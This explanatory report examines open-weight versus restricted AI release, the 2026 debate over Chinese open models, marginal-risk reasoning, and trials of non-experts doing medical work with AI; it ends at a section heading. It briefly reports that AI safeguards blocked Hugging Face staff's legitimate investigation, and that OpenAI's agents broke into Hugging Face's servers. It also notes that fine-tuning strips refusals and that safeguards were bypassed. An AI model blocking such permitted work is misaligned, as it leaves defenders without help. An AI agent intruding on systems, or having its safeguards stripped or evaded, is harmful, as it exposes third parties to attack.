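# Open Release or Restricted Access: How Wide Access to Powerful AI Affects Quality and Safety

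## What does it mean to open or restrict access to an AI model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers and a program that uses them to answer requests. Whoever trains the model decides who can use it. A developer can allow no outside access at all. It can run the model as an online service, for everyone or only for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Or it can publish the file so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. People usually call a model "open" if its file is published and "closed" otherwise, though there are many arrangements in between.

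The choice between open and restricted access matters more as models get better at specialist work. Current models write software, find security holes and answer expert-level questions in science, so a person with no training in a subject can ask for work that used to need a professional. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether giving everyone that ability makes the resulting work better and safer, or worse.

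### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training gradually adjusts billions of them until the model produces useful output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison, and the file is enough to run the model or change it.

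The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, or further training on additional examples. Developers fine-tune models to handle a minority language or draft legal documents, for example. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of fine-tuning as minimal. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

That habit is a safeguard, a measure that stops or detects harmful use. Developers train refusals into the model's weights, while other safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's computers. For Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and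 weaker model. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also keeps all traffic for 30 days so its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, they include the refusals trained into the model but not the developer's other safeguards. For example, the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. By Mistral's own figures, the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests. But according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned that the protections on its online service do not carry over automatically to copies that other people run, so those people have to build their own.

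### The levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a six-level scale of access, from fully closed to fully open, that many later writers have borrowed. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most of the well-known open models. The scale needs finer steps in the middle to describe the releases of 2026, because providers now sort users by who they are.

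**Internal use only** is the most closed form of access. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher both started this way. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. If they do, they see the examples the company picks, which Solaiman points out may give a poor idea of what the model can do.

A developer can then give access to **vetted partners**, organisations that it chooses one by one. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Partners normally send requests to the model provider's service and never hold the weights. Sending them the weights would be riskier because, as Solaiman notes, the developer cannot fully monitor whether partners pass them on.

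People or organisations can apply for access as **verified users**, and the provider admits those that meet its conditions. This lets it reach many more users than it could pick by hand. In June 2026 Anthropic announced plans for two such programmes, one for cybersecurity organisations and one for biology. Researchers in the biology programme would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on.

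Most people use AI models through a **public service with safeguards**, either a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without seeing its weights. Shevlane calls this kind of control "structured access", a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also uses. Because the developer owns the interface, it can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke access.

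Anyone can download a model with **open weights**, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot AI's Kimi. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Running a downloaded model can still be difficult, because the largest ones need far more computing power than a personal computer has, and many users rent that power from a hosting company. Some developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in the licence.

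A **full release** adds the training data and the code, so that others can check what went into the model and try to rebuild it. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin as examples, but these are exceptions. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate label than "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues against treating openness as a yes-or-no matter, because the precise benefits and risks depend on which components the developer publishes.

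The table shows what each side can do at each level, assuming that vetted partners and verified users reach the model through the provider's service.

| | Internal use only | Vetted partners | Verified users | Public service with safeguards | Open weights | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider can:** | | | | | | |
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on its own service | Only on its own service |
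| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Yes, often less strictly | Yes, often less strictly | Yes | Only on its own service | Only on its own service |
| Limit the amount of use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on its own service | Only on its own service |
| Ban a user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from its own service | Only from its own service |
| Patch a flaw | Yes | Yes, for all users | Yes, for all users | Yes, for all users | Can only offer a new version | Can only offer a new version |
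| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **User can:** | | | | | | |
| Inspect the model | Staff only | No | No | No | Weights | Weights, data and code |
| Adapt it | Staff only | If the provider offers fine-tuning | If the provider offers fine-tuning | If the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, or retrain it from the start |
| Run it privately | Staff only | No | No | No | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware |
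| Keep it unchanged | Staff only | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The biggest change comes when users get the model's weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls this the critical boundary because past it a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down. Going from open weights to full release matters less for most purposes. It greatly helps people who want to study or reproduce a model, but open weights are enough for someone who only wants to run or alter one.

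The "only on its own service" cells also omit that a company hosting someone else's open-weight model can add its own filters and ban customers. A customer who objects can move to another host or to private hardware, so these measures probably restrain casual users more than determined ones.

### Why nobody can take back an open release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues note that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, which is a real barrier for many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. If the model has a flaw, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who benefit from the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

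The provider of a closed model has much more room to change or withdraw it after release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to its model Fable 5. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of the model's safeguards, and it had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. In the log that Willison (2026) published, the model replies just before 6:58 pm Pacific time, and the next request, a minute later, returns only an error message. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored the service on 1 July. The new classifier also raised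 more false alarms on routine coding requests.

No publisher of open weights could have done any of that. But for almost three weeks, the shutdown also cut off every customer who was doing nothing wrong. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model don't face this risk, which for some is a large part of its appeal.

Developers have a reason to start with a closed model because they can publish its weights later but can't take them back once they do. The value of waiting depends on what they learn in the meantime and on whether someone else publishes an equivalent model first.

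OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by current standards, in stages in 2019. It published four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI left time between releases to study the risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Outside partners did some of this research. At Cornell University, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale, and the score rose only from 6.72 for the August model to 6.91 for the full one. That small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so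 far".

It's hard to say what the delay achieved. The lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The stronger argument for the delay is probably that it gave later developers a procedure to copy.

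A closed model may not stay closed. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. Thieves could in principle steal the weights of a far more capable model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, and the provider cannot recall answers it has already sent.

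After GPT-2, large companies mostly moved towards services. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, and Solaiman found that the more powerful language models up to 2022 tended to be closed. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA, the first in a run of strong open-weight models that continued with releases from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2, when the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. On 9 June it offered one new model in what it calls "two configurations". Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners and had some of those safeguards lifted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less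 than three months earlier the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. Anthropic kept both versions for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and relaxed the public version's safeguards enough to permit some searching for software vulnerabilities.

### Honest mistakes and malicious success

When people argue about whether access is "safe", they may have either of two quite different harms in mind.

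Honest users can make mistakes when they rely on a model. Suppose someone with no legal training asks a model to draft a lease and misses a clause that a lawyer would know the local courts won't enforce. Bengio and colleagues class the model's error as a malfunction, a failure to work as the developer or user intended. The user's mistake often involves what they call automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny.

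The other kind of harm occurs when the model does what a malicious user wants and someone else suffers for it. Solaiman discusses "Malicious Use and Unintentional Misuse" under a single heading, but her examples there (deepfakes, disinformation, illegal material) are nearly all of deliberate misuse. This emphasis is fairly typical of writing on AI release, and it makes honest mistakes easy to forget.

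It is important to distinguish harm from a model's errors from harm from its misuse, because a better model can reduce the first and increase the second. A model that makes fewer errors helps someone drafting a lease, but it also helps an attacker whose mistakes had been protecting other people. A trial in which novices do much better with AI can therefore be good or bad news, depending on the task.

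Safeguards also affect the two harms differently. A filter for weapons or hacking won't stop a model from confidently getting tenancy law wrong. It can also block legitimate work, because many requests are dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful ends. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, whoever was asking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face staff wanted to reverse-engineer the attack. The safeguards on leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported.

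People who fine-tune a model with open weights can weaken its safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened to well-meaning users who were fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to reveal the damage.

Both harms should be compared with what people would have done without the model. A tenant might search the web, pay a lawyer or simply sign, and an attacker has search engines and existing hacking tools. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that judging releases by marginal risk can allow a large increase in danger over a long series of releases, even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last.

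## Why do people disagree about whether wide access is safer?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, partly for fear of a crippling cyberattack. Much of the American technology industry publicly objected. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. By then the public argument had covered most of the disagreements about access.

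### The letter for open weights

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Microsoft later posted the letter with more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most of the letter is about economics: lower prices, more competition and less dependence on a single supplier. Its safety case takes up only two paragraphs.

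The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and respond to attacks. Hugging Face's staff had this problem after the July break-in, until they turned to open-weight models. This is probably the clearest real case in the letter's favour. It doesn't prove that only open weights would have worked, because a closed provider could have lifted its safeguards for the investigators, though they would have had to ask for this in the middle of an attack.

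The signatories also expect outside scrutiny to make models safer, as they believe it did for open-source software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, partly agree. Some research on how models work needs the weights, and developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them. But weights alone reveal little about the training data, and publishing them doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that malicious users may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

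The letter's other safety argument is that a few closed providers are "single points of failure". A breach or a bad decision at one of them affects everyone who relies on it, as customers of Fable 5 found during its three-week shutdown. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about "monoculture", where many applications depend on one model. They compare it to the dependence on Intel and ARM processors that made the Meltdown and Spectre attacks so serious.

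Popular open models can create the same problem, though. Open weights reduce dependence on a few companies more reliably than dependence on a few models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flaw in a widely used base model can spread to everything people build on it. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

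The letter admits that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It calls a ban the wrong response but gives no measurements of the risk or the defensive benefit.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

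Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether model weights are public, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

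He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their developers intended. Here he does think open weights may be riskier, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the model. He proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter's economic argument. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

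The two sides are partly talking about different fields. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, where a company can run the attacker's model on its own software and fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. In biology, having the same model as a terrorist does not give a hospital a vaccine. Open access quite possibly helps defenders more in cybersecurity and attackers more in biology.

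Neither document has much evidence about whether wide access does more to help or harm safety. Amodei also makes the letter sound more certain than it is, since it says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. He wants testing before release to settle the question, but tests are better at showing what an attacker could do with a model than at predicting how quickly thousands of defenders will use it.

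Neither side proposes a ban, so in practice they mostly disagree about what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a safety test. The letter doesn't discuss this. Amodei praises only open models without dangerous capabilities, and that category may shrink. In August, Astral Codex Ten's neutral essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* noted that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

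### Who gains from each position

Nearly everyone in this exchange has a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells the chips used to run downloaded models. Replit, which signed the letter, builds its coding service on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for access, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* notes.

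Anthropic is one of those rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe describes companies like Anthropic and OpenAI as vulnerable to cheaper competitors, though he believes many of their views on safety are sincere. Amodei opposed the ban that would have protected his company most directly, but the chip controls and action on distillation he supports would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

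It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed. As Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out, they depend on closed models just as Anthropic does. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried that the government would decide which models companies can offer.

We can't judge who is right from these interests, but it is notable when someone concedes a point against their own interest. For example, Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, is one of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

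### Concentrated power and political freedom

If AI becomes essential to work and politics, whoever controls access to it has power over everyone else. This argument for openness could hold even if open models lead to more attacks.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, its provider can read her requests, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. Closed services also generally require a card from an approved bank, which excludes billions of people. A model on her own computer avoids all of these problems. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI, admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need. A dissident who wants a stronger model may have to rent computing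 power, which would expose her to some of the same risks again.

The economic version of the argument is about who owns AI. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies must rent capable AI from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt it. Kapoor and colleagues write that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while people who build on an open model can set different rules. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger.

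Open weights redistribute only some of this power. Kapoor and colleagues think open weights are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. Training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices for rented computing, and leading models now cost far more. A few wealthy organisations therefore still decide what everyone else can download, and they can change their decisions. Meta launched its flagship Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then promised in August to publish the weights, NDTV reported. Authoritarian governments can also download open models, and Gladstein himself says that they already use AI for surveillance and censorship.

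People also differ in how much misuse they would tolerate to avoid depending on a few companies. This is a question of values, so better data on attacks would not fully resolve this part of the debate.

### Who has to prove their case?

When evidence is thin, the choice between open and restricted release depends largely on which side has to provide it. An AI Frontiers essay argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Risk estimates would have to meet a minimum level of confidence, because otherwise a frightening but speculative forecast could justify almost any restriction. The essay still accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that restrictions threaten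 innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

The August 2025 AI Frontiers essay relies partly on a judgement that even the best models offered attackers "only negligible advantages". That judgement has since become harder to defend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by February 2026 several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

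People who want developers to prove safety first usually point out that nobody can take back an open release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves on release. This is sensible for a model close to a dangerous threshold, but waiting also keeps the model from people who would have used it for something good.

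Astral Codex Ten proposes waiting for a small disaster before restricting open weights, on the theory that governments ignore approaching threats but react strongly once something has happened. It argues that AI-assisted hacking would probably do serious but limited damage first, and that bioterrorism would too, since most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median death toll in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. The essay concedes that bioterrorism attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be none between the time AI makes an attack twice as effective and the time it makes one a thousand times as effective. Waiting also means that the model behind the small disaster would already be on many people's computers, and a ban would not remove it.

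### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to make these arguments easier to test by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. For example, a model adds little risk by repeating facts about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia, even if those facts are dangerous.

Their framework has six steps. The table summarises how they applied it to two kinds of misuse in February 2024.

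| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw can be enough | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
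| 3. Assess the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known cases of malicious users succeeding with open models | Documented cases; fine-tuned models can depict a specific person and need little skill |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce it | Defenders can use models too and know their own systems better | Difficult, because many models run on a phone or laptop |
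| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The conclusion about software is now dated because the leading models have become much better at hacking. But the sixth step still identifies the assumption to recheck, which is that defenders have better access to the best tools than attackers do.

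Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be correct, they say, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. Some of the disagreement between researchers arose because they had examined different steps.

The framework has limits, which its creators acknowledge. It does not weigh the risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also deals only with deliberate misuse and leaves out honest users' mistakes, which hardly come up in the letter or in Amodei's reply either.

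### An invented example

The two sides would need to know how each kind of access changes the number of successful attacks. As an invented example, suppose malicious people make 1,000 attempts at some kind of attack. With existing tools, 10 succeed. With a closed model whose safeguards stop most misuse, 12 succeed, and if the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, 20 succeed.

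The open model adds 10 successful attacks compared with existing tools and 8 compared with the guarded closed model. The second number is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights.

Openness might also help defenders. To cancel the 8 extra attacks, their work would have to cut successful attacks by 40%, from 20 to 12. If it cut them by only 25%, 15 would still succeed. Only defensive work that the open release makes possible counts here, because anything defenders could do equally well with the closed model would also reduce the 12 attacks that succeed without the release.

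The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the closed model's safeguards let 18 attacks through, openness would add only 2, and a 10% cut in successful attacks would offset them. This is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But open weights might attract more attackers. If attempts rose to 1,500 with the same success rate, 30 would succeed, and defenders would need a 60% cut to get back to 12.

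Nobody knows most of these inputs. Many failed attacks leave no public record, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it. Uplift trials measure how well people do particular tasks, not how often they complete an attack. The defensive cut is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how many organisations adopt the model and whether they do so before attackers do. The example also treats all successful attacks as equal, although a pandemic would do far more harm than a stolen password.

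### Small increases and a moving baseline

The calculation so far covers a single release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about small increases adding up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten releases raises the number of successful attacks by 5% over the one before. Because the increases compound, the total increase is about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Starting from the 12 attacks that succeed with the guarded closed model, ten such releases would bring the number to about 19.5. A developer that refused to go from 12 to 20 in one step could therefore reach almost the same number in ten steps, with no single increase large enough to cause alarm.

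People disagree about whether wide access is safer because the baseline for measuring added risk can change. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available and so rises with each new one. The paper found that developers' safety policies don't consistently use the same baseline.

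OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Before releasing it in 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Compared with those models, gpt-oss added little. But the best models tested were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which is much less reassuring.

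A moving baseline can also weaken protections on closed models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety policies let them reduce their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that comparing each model with existing ones could easily let the overall risk grow exponentially, and calls this "a slippery slope" for open-weight releases in particular. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* uses the example of a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic to argue that other people's recklessness is no excuse for adding to it.

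This criticism goes a little too far. If an equivalent model is already public, withholding another one prevents very little, and a developer needs to know that. But the comparison doesn't show whether the total risk has become too high. It would be better to report both baselines, and Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this: test each release against existing models, then periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

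Risk does not have to rise with every release. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Stronger defences are also nearly the only way to bring the total risk from open-weight models back down, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

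## How well do non-experts do legitimate expert work with AI?

Researchers have fairly often studied how well honest users diagnose illnesses, answer customers, analyse data and write software with AI models. The results vary widely. In some studies the least skilled people improved the most, and in others people did worse with a model than without one.

How much AI appears to help non-experts depends a lot on the comparison. A model on its own can score far higher than a person using it, and that person may do no better than someone with a search engine. A high score for the model alone therefore doesn't guarantee that it will help non-experts do better work.

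### Medical advice for lay people

People ask ChatGPT more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much such conversations help. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. Participants had to say what might be wrong and whether to treat it at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever it liked, which was mostly a search engine. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives these results:

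| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The chat logs help explain the gap. Many participants left out details the model needed, even though they had the scenario in front of them. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the same bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache" and got a suggestion that it was a migraine, with advice to rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient.

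The models still named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73% of cases, but participants often didn't adopt it. So roughly half or more of the drop from the models' own score came after the model had given a correct answer, perhaps alongside wrong ones that a lay person has little basis for ruling out.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the score for the models alone is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written those questions. This is a good point, since someone who can turn a patient's story into a clear list of symptoms has already done part of a doctor's job. Even so, the control group did better at naming the condition without the chatbots than other participants did with them.

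The models in the Oxford study were among the best available in late 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Mahdi doubts that more medical knowledge would have helped, since "the problem was interaction with people". Later tests suggest that this is only part of the problem. OpenAI launched a consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, with variations that produced 960 answers. Even with no patients involved, the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies.

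AI models are probably less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own words. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found this drop in accuracy in tests of twelve fairly small open-weight models.

Developers can design chatbots to guide the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions that guided them step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better fitted to the patient's situation than those with the plain chatbot, and about as safe. Participants who used the guided versions also felt prepared more often. These results are encouraging, but the study had no group without AI, and feeling prepared does not guarantee a better diagnosis. The task was also relatively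 safe, because the patient was about to see a doctor anyway.

People with some training can get much more from a model than people with none. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students, mostly in about their eighth semester, diagnosed a set of cases. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. For one disease, granulomatosis with polyangiitis, 85.3% of students with a model did so and none of those without. The students with a model presumably knew enough to describe the case and recognise a plausible answer, even if they couldn't have made the diagnosis alone. This study differs from the Oxford one in too many ways to prove that training explains the different results.

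### A second check for clinicians

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and the officer can choose whether to open a yellow warning. The officer must read a red warning before continuing the visit, but still decides what to do.

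Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without it. Officers with the tool also learned to avoid mistakes before it warned them. The share of their visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

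Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be chance. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study together, and both organizations had an interest in its success.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered some other harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible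 range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, and most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. They later estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

Reviewers again preferred the AI group's work, including its diagnoses and treatment plans. But they judged written records, and a tool that prompts officers to complete their notes could improve the records more than the care. The trial found no clear change in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Penda's standards were already unusually high, so a weaker clinic might gain more from the tool.

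The trial also shows that officers often did not fully follow good advice. A panel of doctors examined 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the warnings were unjustified. These trained officers often seem to have trusted the model too little, whereas much of the writing on AI mistakes is about people who trust a model too readily.

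Penda wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o, including Kenyan treatment guidelines, and did not need a special medical model or access to any model's weights. It designed the tool so that another model could replace GPT-4o. Most of the work went into deciding when the tool should interrupt and persuading staff to use it. Officers had to press a button to consult an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

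### Office work and tasks beyond the model

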